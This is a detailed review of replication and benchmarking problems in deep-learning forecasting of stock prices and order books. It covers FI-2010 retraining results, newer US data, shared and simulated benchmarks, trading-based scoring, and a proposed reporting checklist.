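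The FI-2010 labels use a threshold θ chosen to balance the classes at k = 5, where 35 percent of the labels are "stable". The share is 63 percent at k = 1 and 25 percent at k = 10. The data were released already filtered, normalised and labelled, so researchers can't recover the original order book, try another normalisation or threshold, or work out what a trader would have earned. The usual split keeps the last three days for testing, so thirteen papers published between 2017 and 2022 tested their models on the same three days of trading.

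### Fifteen models on the original data

Prata and colleagues trained every model with five seeds at each of five horizons, which makes 375 runs per dataset. They compare the models by F1 score. For a single class such as "up", F1 combines precision P (the share of "up" predictions that were right) with recall R (the share of actual rises that the model caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The overall score is an average over the three classes. If they count equally, a model that always predicts the same class scores at most 33 percent. Prata and colleagues treat any run at or below 33 percent as a failure.

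The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over horizons. Most of the names are the original papers' labels for convolutional, recurrent or attention-based networks.

| Model | Published | Retrained on FI-2010 | US shares, July 2021 | US shares, February 2022 | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransLOB | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 | Yes |
| AxialLOB | 82.0 | 73.4 | 59.5 | 58.6 | No |
| BiN-CTABL | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 | No |
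| DeepLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 | Yes |
| DeepLOB-Att | 78.8 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 58.9 | Yes |
| DLA | 78.7 | 73.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 | No |
| CTABL | 74.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 | Yes |
| ATNBoF | 67.1 | 40.9 | 53.1 | 48.0 | Yes |
| DAIN | 66.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 54.1 | Yes |
| LSTM | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 56.1 | No |
| CNN1 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 | No |
| TLONBoF | 53.0 | 49.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 | Yes |
| MLP | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 | No |
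| CNN-LSTM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 | No |
| CNN2 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 55.8 | No |
| Mean | 67.5 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 55.8 | |

On the original data, ten of the fifteen models scored 3 to 28 points below their published results. TransLOB, a Transformer, had the highest published score but dropped to ninth place. The LSTM matched its published score, and the other four models did at least slightly better than theirs.

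The first two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because some of the original papers covered only some of the five horizons. For example, this makes BiN-CTABL seem to have gained 2.5 points. Prata and colleagues also compute a closeness score, which is 100 minus the average gap at the horizons that the original paper reported, minus the standard deviation of those gaps. BiN-CTABL scores 99.7, so its average gap at those horizons is at most 0.3 points, which makes it the clearest successful replication in the study. Five of the fifteen models score above 90, while TransLOB scores 69.9 and ATNBoF 66.1.

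The closeness score also falls when a model does better than published. CNN-LSTM gets only 75.7 because it did about 21 points better. Its developers had fed it 42 quantities derived from the order book, and Prata and colleagues replaced these with the 40 raw numbers. They made the same change to DAIN, TLONBoF and DLA, so they tested changed versions of all four models.

Chance probably explains part of the pattern. The seven highest published scores average 80.0, and the same models average 71.0 after retraining. The five lowest rise from an average of 50.9 to 53.9. An extreme score that was partly luck tends to move back towards the middle when someone repeats the experiment, even if the original researchers made no mistake.

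About half of all training runs failed during the search for settings. Five of the models had scores that varied by more than 5 points between runs, so a published score from a single run of one of them could have been well above or below that model's average.

### The same designs on newer shares

For the second test, Prata and colleagues used order books for six US shares on Nasdaq, including Netflix and Cisco. The data covered ten trading days in July 2021 and ten in February 2022, when the crisis in Ukraine had made markets more volatile. They trained every model from scratch on the first six days of each period, used the next two for validation and tested on the last two. They also searched again for batch sizes and learning rates, since most models did poorly with the settings from FI-2010.

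Five of the fifteen models in Prata and colleagues' table (MLP, DAIN, CNN2, TLONBoF and ATNBoF) score higher on the 2021 data, after retraining, than they did on FI-2010, although the paper says that all models perform significantly worse on new data. The large drops are among the models that scored highest on FI-2010. The top six averaged 73.0 there and 59.6 on the 2021 shares. Scores for all fifteen models ranged from 40.9 to 82.6 on FI-2010, but only from 53.1 to 61.2 on the 2021 data.

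With scores this close together, the models are harder to tell apart. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, Prata and colleagues found no significant difference in nine on FI-2010 and 41 on the 2021 data.

The models' ranking changed less than their scores. The rank correlation between the retrained results on FI-2010 and the results on the 2021 data is 0.85, but between the published and retrained scores on FI-2010 it is only 0.64. The order of the models therefore changed more between publication and retraining on the same dataset than between FI-2010 and the 2021 data. The best six models are the same in 2021, but in February 2022 DLA falls to eighth and CNN1 takes sixth place, although Prata and colleagues say that the top six stay the same in both newer periods.

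They offer two explanations for the lower scores. US shares may be harder to predict, because Nasdaq is more liquid and efficient than the Finnish market, with about three times as many events in the same number of days. The best models may also overfit FI-2010. Since the models were retrained from random weights, the overfitting would have to come from researchers keeping designs that happened to suit three days in June 2010, rather than from models memorising Finnish prices.

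A comparison of two models supports the second explanation. BiN-CTABL is CTABL with an added normalisation layer. The layer adds 13.0 points on FI-2010, but only 1.5 on the 2021 data and 1.1 on the 2022 data. It may have corrected something specific to the way FI-2010 was prepared, but the comparison can't confirm this because the newer data also come from a different market and different years. Testing both models on raw order books for the same Finnish shares from another month would separate these causes.

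A score near 58 percent is well above the 33 percent of a constant prediction, so the networks detect some predictive signal in US order books. Prata and colleagues didn't compare them with a very simple rule, such as predicting a rise whenever buyers' orders outweigh sellers', but they did test two methods based on decision trees. At k = 5 on FI-2010, random forests scored 51 percent and XGBoost 65 percent, against 87.7 percent for BiN-CTABL.

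### How far later order-book studies agree

*TensorLOB* (2026) proposes a new order-book network and retests ten older methods, with results that partly agree with earlier ones. At the shortest horizon, BiN-CTABL and DeepLOB again do well, with F1 scores of 80.9 and 79.2. The new network scores 82.5, but its 1.6-point lead over BiN-CTABL is about as large as the variation between BiN-CTABL's own runs (1.7 points).

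Six of the ten older methods have the same accuracy (70.7 percent), precision (50.0) and F1 (58.6), with no variation between runs. A model that always predicts the most common class would get exactly these scores if that class made up 70.7 percent of the test set. Precision would be 0.707², or 0.50, and F1 weighted by class size would be 0.707 × (2 × 0.707 / 1.707), or 0.586. One of the six is CTABL, which came fifth in the Prata study. Its result here looks like a training failure, much like the failed runs in that study, so beating it is not evidence that the new network is good.

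The calculation also shows that two F1 scores may not be comparable. The constant prediction scores 58.6 percent when the three classes are weighted by size and 27.6 percent when they are counted equally. The 33 percent limit that Prata and colleagues use for failed runs suggests that they count the classes equally. A model that has learned nothing could get a weighted score of 58.6 percent, which is higher than the average of their fifteen models on US shares in either period.

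Other recent papers provide weaker evidence. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026), which runs small models inside network switches, describes its results as comparable to those of an earlier study on the same datasets. That study's F1 scores ranged from 40.84 to 76.58 percent, a range wide enough to include almost any working model and 14 of the 15 retrained averages on FI-2010. *An Efficient deep learning model to Predict Stock Price Movement* (2025) cites the drop on new data as background, so it does not independently confirm it.

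### Replications outside order books

The S&P 500 test by Sitaula and Opitz is also a replication, because they took their economic inputs and five-day window from a 2022 study by Bhandari and colleagues, which reported that a single-layer LSTM forecast the next day's close better than deeper LSTMs. Sitaula and Opitz also found that single-layer networks did better, both when comparing the best network of each kind and on average over all six sizes (an RMSE of 55.35 points against 55.66).

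The finding replicated, but it has little practical value because all these networks did worse than the no-change forecast. A replication that compares only the original models can confirm their ranking without showing whether any of them can forecast.

Zeng and colleagues argued in 2023 that simple linear models match or beat Transformers, based on general forecasting data and the Transformers of the time. In Saidd's comparison of nine networks, the linear model DLinear came fifth, which Saidd regards as consistent with this claim. DLinear did finish well ahead of Autoformer, an older Transformer, but it finished behind PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer, so the claim doesn't extend to newer Transformers on Saidd's data.

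### Missing code

Many reviews of the field don't count how often researchers share code and data. Akşehir and Kılıç organised their review of 49 stock-forecasting studies around six questions about models, inputs, feature selection, noise removal, data splits and error measures. They also compared six earlier reviews on eight criteria, none of which concerns code or data. They note that 25 of the 49 articles are free to read, but this doesn't show whether the studies' code or data are available.

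In the order-book study, Prata and colleagues found public code for seven of the fifteen models, or seven of the thirteen papers behind them. They rewrote the other eight models from the descriptions, and three of the seven because the public code used a different software library from theirs. A mistake in any of these eleven rewrites would look like a failure of the original model.

Prata and colleagues name missing code and undeclared settings as two possible reasons for the shortfalls. Their results don't show that missing code was the main problem, since the seven models with public code have a lower average closeness score (79.9) than the eight without (86.9). The two worst replications, TransLOB and ATNBoF, both had public code. With fifteen models the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that releasing a network's code isn't enough if the training settings or the data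 preparation are missing.

Papers may also describe their own code releases inaccurately. Saidd's introduction promises the complete pipeline, but its reproducibility statement notes that the full training code is missing. The statement still describes a command-line interface for tuning, training and evaluation, and says that repository files specify the software versions. A reviewer counting studies with open code would misclassify this one by relying on the introduction.

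### Data that others cannot obtain, or that change

Licences prevent many researchers from sharing their inputs. *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* uses US share data from the Center for Research in Security Prices, which universities pay for. FI-2010 is free, but copyright prevents Prata and colleagues from releasing their 2021 and 2022 datasets. Anyone who wants to check the drop in performance on newer shares must therefore pay the data provider an annual fee and rebuild the datasets from their description. The cost of newer data is one reason so many papers relied on the same ten days from 2010.

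Free data can change after publication. Dividend adjustments alter a share's past prices, and official economic statistics can change too. Sitaula and Opitz give their models the US unemployment rate, and the government revises the seasonally adjusted figures for recent years every January. A researcher who follows their description but downloads the series a few years later will train on slightly different numbers and will not match the published errors exactly. Keeping a dated copy of the inputs prevents this where the licence allows it.

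Experiments with hosted models, which run only on a provider's servers, are harder to repeat. The provider can withdraw a model or update it without changing its name, and outsiders have no copy of the old version. A newer version's training data may also include the test period. If a model's weights are public, as with Chronos-2, a researcher can name the version and run it again years later. For a hosted model, the saved forecasts may be the only part of the experiment that anyone can check.

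### Undocumented settings

Even careful papers contain gaps that would stop another researcher from reproducing their results. Sitaula and Opitz say they searched over only Adam, Nadam and AdamW as optimisers, but their results tables list RMSprop as the chosen optimiser for six of the 24 network configurations. Someone who followed the text would try 27 combinations of settings for each network and could not reach the published choice for those six. If the search did include RMSprop, it covered 36 combinations. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion about the no-change forecast.

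The code for the equity-portfolio benchmark labels some standard versions of general architectures with the names of well-known forecasting systems. The study's appendix lists which model each label refers to. Someone who runs the code without checking that list could report a result for a system the study never tested.

Two of the fifteen models that Prata and colleagues retrained had no published training settings, and four more had incomplete ones. They filled the gaps by trying five batch sizes and four learning rates, and they acknowledge that this search may have missed better settings. A low retrained score can therefore come from problems in the original paper, the replication or both. The LSTM had no published settings but still matched its published score exactly, so missing settings don't always prevent a replication.

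### The choice of assets and years

A replication can also fail when both studies are correct, because the original result held only for certain assets or years. BiN-CTABL can beat AxialLOB on five Finnish shares in June 2010 even if it does worse on US shares in 2021. Showing that BiN-CTABL is the better model for order books in general requires tests on more than one market and period.

The equity-portfolio benchmark shows how much the choice of assets can affect results. Each day it ranks thousands of US shares by forecast return, buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth. The table gives Sharpe ratios after trading costs of 20 basis points for portfolios ranging from the whole market to only the largest companies. Ridge regression is a linear method that keeps its coefficients small.

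| Model | All shares | Largest 2,000 | Largest 1,000 | Largest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | −1.98 | −2.89 | −1.93 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | −0.68 | −0.92 | −0.24 |
| Transformer, first version | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Transformer, second version | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

Ridge regression and the LSTM tie for first place when the study includes all shares. Among the largest 2,000 companies, both lose money and the two Transformers lead. A researcher who repeated the study with only large companies, which are easier to trade and have better data, would therefore favor the Transformers instead.

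Results also depend on which years are tested. The full test runs from the end of March 2020 to the end of 2024, and a second version leaves out 2020, which removes 16 percent of the days. Before trading costs, leaving out 2020 lowers the GRU's Sharpe ratio from 0.28 to −0.34 and raises that of N-BEATS from 0.06 to 0.56. The leading models change little. When the study instead splits the test period in half, the rank correlation between the two halves is 0.80, but TSMixer-8, a middle-ranked model, falls from an average rank of 5.2 to 9.7.

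Model rankings change most with market volatility. The study scores each model on seven criteria, including returns, trading costs and losses, then applies thousands of random weightings of those criteria and counts how often each model ranks first. The LSTM ranks first in 47 percent of the weightings on volatile days but in 0.9 percent on calm days. The first Transformer's share rises from 9 percent on volatile days to 34 percent on calm days. Two teams that each tested these models on a single year could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the LSTM without either making an error.

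Profits in short tests can depend even more directly on the assets chosen. Prata and colleagues simulated trading in six shares, without transaction fees, on the last days of their July 2021 data. The models made money only on Netflix and Landstar, the two shares with the highest average daily returns, and most of them lost money on the two with the lowest. Testing the same models on six other companies could have made them look profitable or useless.

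## What would make comparisons and reports fairer?

The easiest improvement is to add a row to the results table with the error of the no-change forecast on the paper's own test data. Readers can then see whether any of the paper's models beats that forecast, and the researcher has no extra network to train. Larger projects try to remove other differences between studies with shared datasets, simulated markets, trading tests and live competitions. Each of these solves part of the problem but introduces new choices.

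### Shared data

Two teams can download the same raw prices and end up with different datasets. The Office of Financial Research lists decisions that cause this, such as which securities count as tradable, how to treat stale or unreliable prices, and how to handle quotes that are probably wrong because they would allow a riskless profit. If a team tests a new method only on data it cleaned itself, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the cleaning.

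*An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, by Jeremiah Bejarano and coauthors, takes the cleaning rules for each asset class from an established paper on that market and gives every method the same cleaned data. The *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository* appears to be the code behind this benchmark, since both have 25 datasets, five of them basis spreads, and about a dozen methods. Its software downloads and cleans the raw data, then recreates key tables and figures from the original papers before any forecasting starts. This check can help catch cleaning mistakes, which would distort every method's score and couldn't be detected from the ranking alone. When a researcher changes a cleaning rule, the software reruns every later step that depends on it.

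Fixed cleaning rules make the methods comparable, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold under other reasonable rules. Rules from older papers may also suit a different purpose. For example, dropping bonds with short histories may be harmless in a study of average returns, but in a forecasting test it uses information about which bonds will survive. The grouping of datasets can also vary. The repository counts 11 of its 25 datasets as returns, while the Office of Financial Research's results cover 12, so a median over "returns" depends on which grouping a reader uses.

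*FinTSB* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared dataset of Chinese shares designed to cover different market conditions. It divides 15 years of daily data into separate periods of 250 trading days, with about 1,500 shares in each. In each period, 300 shares with abnormally large moves form an "extreme" group. The paper ranks the rest by the number of days on which they rose. The top 300 form the uptrend group, the bottom 300 form the downtrend group, and 300 from the middle form the volatile group. This gives 20 datasets, five for each pattern, each with 175 days for training, 25 for validation and 50 for testing.

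One weakness of the grouping is that Hu and colleagues seem to label the shares using the whole period, including the 50 test days. Suppose each share has an even chance of rising on any day. The quarter of shares that rise most often over 250 days will rise on about 54 percent of those days, in the test days as much as in the training days. A model trained on the uptrend group can learn that its shares tend to rise, which no investor could have known in advance. Labels based only on the training days would avoid this.

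Hu and colleagues score every model with eleven measures: two errors, four correlations between forecasts and returns, and five properties of a simulated portfolio. They also train all the models with the same objective, which combines squared error with a penalty for ranking shares in the wrong order, so no model gains an advantage from being the only one whose training objective matches the score.

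The shared measures still need careful definitions. In Hu and colleagues' printed formulas, the correlations run over time for each share, while *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* uses the same name, RankIC, for a correlation across shares on each day. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. The error columns are also inconsistent. Ridge regression has a mean squared error of 0.012, which means an RMSE of 0.11, but its MAE is 0.325. An MAE can never exceed the RMSE of the same errors, but it does in every row, so either the two columns are on different scales or one of them is wrong.

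### Simulated markets

With real prices, a researcher can see that a model failed but usually can't tell why. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates artificial returns from known processes. There are six kinds, with features such as clustered volatility, extreme outliers, sudden changes of market regime, and jumps that make further jumps more likely. Each kind has five variants that change one property at a time, such as how often the regime switches. If a model does worse when only the switching rate has changed, that change is the cause.

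Each of the 30 settings has 50 series of 2,000 steps, and the models forecast one step ahead from the previous 96. The score is the MAE divided by the standard deviation of the test data. By this score, a simple autoregression is the best of the eleven point forecasts in 27 of the 30 settings. DLinear is best in two, another linear model is best in one, and no Transformer is best in any.

Sun and colleagues conclude that simple models are more robust when the signal is weak, but the results in many of their settings have a simpler explanation. If returns are normally distributed and unpredictable, a forecast of zero scores √(2/π), or 0.798, and a forecast that repeats the last return scores √2 times as much, or 1.128. In the baseline setting for clustered volatility, the autoregression scores 0.797 and the row labelled "Naive" scores 1.127, so the autoregression does about as well as forecasting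 zero, and the naive forecast seems to repeat the last return. Autoformer, at 0.863, beats this naive forecast by 23 percent but is about 8 percent worse than the zero forecast, which the table omits.

Scores also can't be compared between settings, because they divide the MAE by the standard deviation, which outliers raise more. If returns follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a forecast of zero scores 0.64, although these returns are just as unpredictable as normally distributed ones. Because the process that generates the simulated data is known, the table could include the error of the best possible forecast in each setting, which real data can't provide.

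Simulation can also supply as much data as a test needs. Sun and colleagues trained the models on samples of 100 to 1,200 steps and found that the neural networks' point forecasts mostly stopped improving at about 40 percent of the data, although more data kept helping with regime switching. But real markets don't follow any of these formulas. Sun and colleagues note that a good score doesn't guarantee trading profits and that other formulas could change the ranking, so they recommend using the benchmark to supplement real data.

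### Scoring decisions instead of errors

Investors care about the results of their decisions, so some benchmarks turn forecasts into simulated trades. In *FinTSBridge*, 16 methods forecast the S&P 500 five trading days ahead. Every five days, a trading rule compares the forecast price change with its recent average, then buys the index if the forecast is higher and holds cash if it is lower. Low error and high return hardly go together:

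| Forecast | Mean squared error | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0063 | −0.5% |
| PatchTST | 0.0122 | 6.7% |
| PSformer | 0.0136 | 17.9% |
| DLinear | 0.0274 | 15.2% |
| TimeMixer | 0.1483 | 9.2% |
| Informer | 3.0564 | 8.4% |

Across all 16 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and return is 0.14. Excluding the no-change forecast raises it to 0.38. Informer's error is nearly 500 times that of the no-change forecast, but Informer earned more than PatchTST.

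These results fit the argument in *FinTSBridge* that low error alone isn't enough, but they are very noisy. The no-change forecast never predicts a move, so the benchmark's designers added tiny random numbers to it, which made its trades effectively coin flips. Its −0.5 percent return therefore reflects luck. The strategy's annual volatility was 12.4 percent, so over a test of about five years its average annual return has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. Most gaps between the 16 methods are no larger than that.

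The table of trading results has no row for holding the index, which gained about 80 percent, before dividends, from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024. Only PSformer and DLinear made more than that over the test period. PSformer shares two authors with the benchmark and used the settings from its own paper, while the other networks mostly used settings made for other datasets. An independent test would give better evidence of PSformer's performance.

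The shared dataset of Hu and colleagues shows the same mismatch between forecast error and return. Of the forecasting models, ridge regression has the lowest squared error but also the lowest return, 2.6 percent a year. A version of Chronos has the highest return, 36.6 percent, with an ordinary error. Each dataset has only 50 test days, so a Sharpe ratio from one of them has a standard error of about 2.2. Pooling all 20 datasets still leaves a standard error of at least 0.5.

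Hu and colleagues also trained twelve models on data up to 2023 and used them to trade the shares of the CSI 300 index in 2024. They describe the results as remarkably consistent. The models earned between 4.0 and 22.4 percent, with a median of about 15 percent, but the index also gained about 15 percent that year. For half of the models, including the one that earned the most, forecasts were negatively correlated with returns. The models' profits seem to have come mostly from owning shares in a rising market.

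A trading test also requires many new decisions. In *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios*, the Sharpe ratios of five models change greatly with trading costs, with the weighting of the shares, and with limits on the portfolio:

| Model | No costs | 20 basis points | 50 basis points | Weighted by company size, no costs | With portfolio limits, 20 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
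| Ridge regression | 3.88 | 0.60 | −4.30 | 7.95 | −2.37 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 2.48 | −2.32 | −9.49 | −1.51 | −3.99 |
| LSTM | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.21 | −1.25 |
| Transformer, first version | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| Transformer, second version | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.97 | −1.18 |

Ridge regression replaces about 72 percent of its portfolio every day. With trading costs of 20 basis points, this takes about 36 percentage points a year from a 43 percent return. The LSTM trades much less and loses about 9 points. The best model therefore depends on the assumed trading cost. Ridge regression ranks first without costs, the LSTM at 30 basis points, and the first Transformer at 50.

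The last column applies limits that a real fund might have, such as never holding more of a share than 1 percent of its daily trading volume and keeping the portfolio neutral towards the market and each industry. All five models lose money, while the market as a whole had a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 over the same period. Their ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking without costs (rank correlation −0.8). The benchmark attributes ridge regression's loss to its frequent trading, but ridge regression still loses about 8 percent a year when trading costs are added back to the published returns, so the limits alone had removed its profit. Under these limits, only the first Transformer was clearly profitable before costs, at about 10 percent a year.

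The benchmark also compares profits with the rank correlation between forecasts and next-day returns. From 2021 to 2024, ridge regression had a correlation of almost exactly zero and a Sharpe ratio of 4.18 before costs. The explanation given is that its useful forecasts are concentrated among the shares it ranks highest and lowest, the only ones in the portfolio. Rank correlation also ignores the size of returns, so a few very large gains among the highest-ranked shares can produce a profit without changing the correlation much.

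Combining several criteria into one ranking doesn't settle which model is best. Across the benchmark's random weightings of its seven criteria, no model comes first in more than 36 percent of cases. A version of PatchTST that lost 25 percent a year before costs comes first in 17 percent, largely because it trades little. Holding only cash would also score very well on the criteria for turnover and losses.

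### Competitions on future prices

In a live competition, researchers submit forecasts before the outcomes occur, which rules out leakage from the test period and tuning on test results. The best-known example for markets is M6, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran from 2022 to 2023. It covered 100 assets, half US shares and half exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks for about a year, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return over the next four weeks would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. They also submitted the portfolio they would hold.

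The organisers scored the forecasts by comparing the cumulative probabilities with the outcome:

RPS = (1/5) Σ (forecast probability of fifths 1 to j − outcome for fifths 1 to j)²

The sum runs over j from 1 to 5, and the outcome is 1 if the asset finished in one of those fifths and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 20 percent for every fifth always averages 0.16, because exactly 20 assets finish in each fifth. This gave M6 a simple baseline that did not depend on entrants choosing or reporting one.

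Most teams in the M6 competition did no better than the baseline, and the organisers found little connection between the teams' forecasts and their investment decisions. Sun and colleagues cite M6 as evidence that sophisticated deep-learning models often fail to beat simple rules on market returns.

Live competitions are slow, and one year of results is too short to separate skill from luck reliably. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio over one year has a standard error of about 1, so if 100 teams without any skill chose portfolios independently, the best of them would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. Newer models also can't be tested under the same conditions once a competition ends, because their developers already know the outcome. Other researchers can still use the archived forecasts to recompute the scores or apply another measure.

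### A minimum report

Most papers will keep using their own data, so the most practical proposal is a short list of facts that every paper should report. Hewamalage and colleagues give general advice of this kind, including using simple benchmarks and error measures that suit the data. The list below applies this advice to prices. The example entries describe an invented study that compares a Transformer with the linear model DLinear on hourly Bitcoin and euro prices.

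| Item | Entry in the invented study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code versions | Closing prices from a named exchange and a named currency broker, downloaded on 2 February 2026; released code with a version number | Would a second team start from the same prices and program? |
| Test dates | 1 July to 31 December 2025 | Was the market calm or volatile, and could a pretrained model have seen it? |
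| Fitting window of the scaler | Returns divided by their standard deviation from January 2021 to March 2025 | Did later prices affect the inputs? |
| Horizon and averaging rule | Hour 4 only, with a new forecast every hour; geometric mean over the two assets | Does the score pool easier, earlier hours, and can one asset dominate it? |
| Scale of the errors | US dollars, after converting returns back to prices | Is 0.05 an error in dollars, in percent or in standard deviations? |
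| No-change error | 1,000 dollars for Bitcoin, 0.00230 for the euro | How difficult was this test period? |
| Scale-free error for each asset | Theil's U (version U2) against no change | Which market does the model forecast better? |
| Training runs | 10 per model and asset, with mean and standard deviation | Is the score typical or the best of many? |
| Tuning budget | 20 trials per model and asset, chosen by the error from April to June 2025 | Did the new model get more attention than its rivals? |
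| Significance test | Diebold–Mariano test against no change, adjusted for overlapping forecasts, on a run chosen in advance | Could the difference be due to a few unusual days? |

The invented results would then look like this:

| Asset | Forecast | Mean RMSE | Standard deviation between runs | Theil's U | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | No change | 1,000 | | 1.000 | |
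| Bitcoin | Transformer | 996 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.13 |
| Bitcoin | DLinear | 998 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.29 |
| Euro | No change | 0.00230 | | 1.000 | |
| Euro | Transformer | 0.00232 | 0.00002 | 1.009 | 0.07 |
| Euro | DLinear | 0.00230 | 0.00001 | 1.000 | 0.95 |

Without the list, the paper might report only an average RMSE of 498 for the Transformer and 499 for DLinear, and call the Transformer the better model. The full report shows that this lead comes entirely from Bitcoin. The geometric mean of Theil's U is 1.002 for the Transformer and 0.999 for DLinear, so overall the Transformer is slightly worse than a no-change forecast and DLinear is about as good as one.

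The other entries show how uncertain even this is. On Bitcoin, the two models differ by 2 dollars, and an 80 percent chance of confirming that gap would require about 33 runs of each. The Transformer's U of 0.996 corresponds to an R² of 0.8 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of confirming a gain of that size would require about 2,000 independent forecasts, but six months contain only about 1,100 separate four-hour periods. A reader can therefore tell that the result is inconclusive without contacting the researchers.

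Nuñez Perez and colleagues come close to this standard in a study of two shares and the S&P 500. They include forecasts of zero return and of the average past return, fit the scaler on training data, report errors for both returns and prices, and save the settings and forecasts of every run. In one-day-ahead forecasts, all their models fit the price level about equally well, but R² on returns is close to zero or negative, and the Diebold–Mariano tests give no consistent evidence that any model beats the simple forecasts.

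The study by Nuñez Perez and colleagues also has two problems that a list can miss. They tune the models without using the test data, but then pick the best model for each asset and horizon by its RMSE on that data, so the chosen model's error will tend to look slightly too low. They acknowledge that the S&P 500 data also cover a longer period than the data for the two shares. Reporting the test dates for each asset and the rule for choosing the final model would make both problems visible.

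### Costs and objections

The most common objection to repeated runs is the computing they need. Saidd's comparison used 648 final runs with three seeds, and ten seeds would have taken 2,160. *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* trains each network with one fixed procedure and leaves repeated training to later work for this reason. But not every model needs the same number of runs. Bringing only Saidd's top two networks to ten seeds would take 336 more runs, and readers would learn more from those than from extra runs of networks that are clearly behind.

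Licences are a harder problem. The *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository* releases its code, but rebuilding all 25 datasets requires access to paid sources such as Bloomberg and OptionMetrics. Hu and colleagues anonymise their shares, which can make data easier to release, but outsiders can't check anonymous prices against another source or clean them differently. When a licence forbids any release of prices, researchers can often still publish the errors of every run and their ratio to the error of a no-change forecast, which at least lets others check the averages and statistical tests.

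A public benchmark is also prone to overfitting, even if each researcher behaves well. Suppose 100 models without any skill forecast the same 1,000 daily returns. By chance, the best will have a correlation with the returns of about 2.5/√1,000, or 0.08. If its forecasts happen to be scaled correctly, its R² will be 0.08², or about 0.6 percent, as large as a realistic gain on stock returns. A similar effect may partly explain why published patterns in stock returns weaken. The *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository* cites research in which predictors of stock returns kept, on average, only 54 percent of their strength outside the original sample. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping part of the test data secret or by limiting how often a team may submit.

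A fixed test period makes results from different years comparable, but it becomes outdated as markets change, and newer pretrained models may have seen its prices in training. Replacing the period solves this, but new scores are then not comparable with older ones until someone reruns the older models on the new data. An automated pipeline makes that much easier. Until the models are rerun, Theil's U allows a rough comparison across test periods because it divides a model's error by the error of a no-change forecast, which is also larger when prices move more.

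Finally, a standard benchmark can narrow research to the problems it contains. The open benchmark from the Office of Financial Research gives each method only past values of the series it forecasts, which rules out models that learn from news or company accounts. Hu and colleagues test mainly Chinese shares, forecasting one day ahead from 20 days of history, which is too short to show the strengths of a network designed for long inputs. A benchmark could fix the test dates, target and scoring but let researchers choose their inputs and how to prepare them. It could rank these entries separately from entries that all use the same inputs, so that readers can see whether an improvement came from the data or the network.
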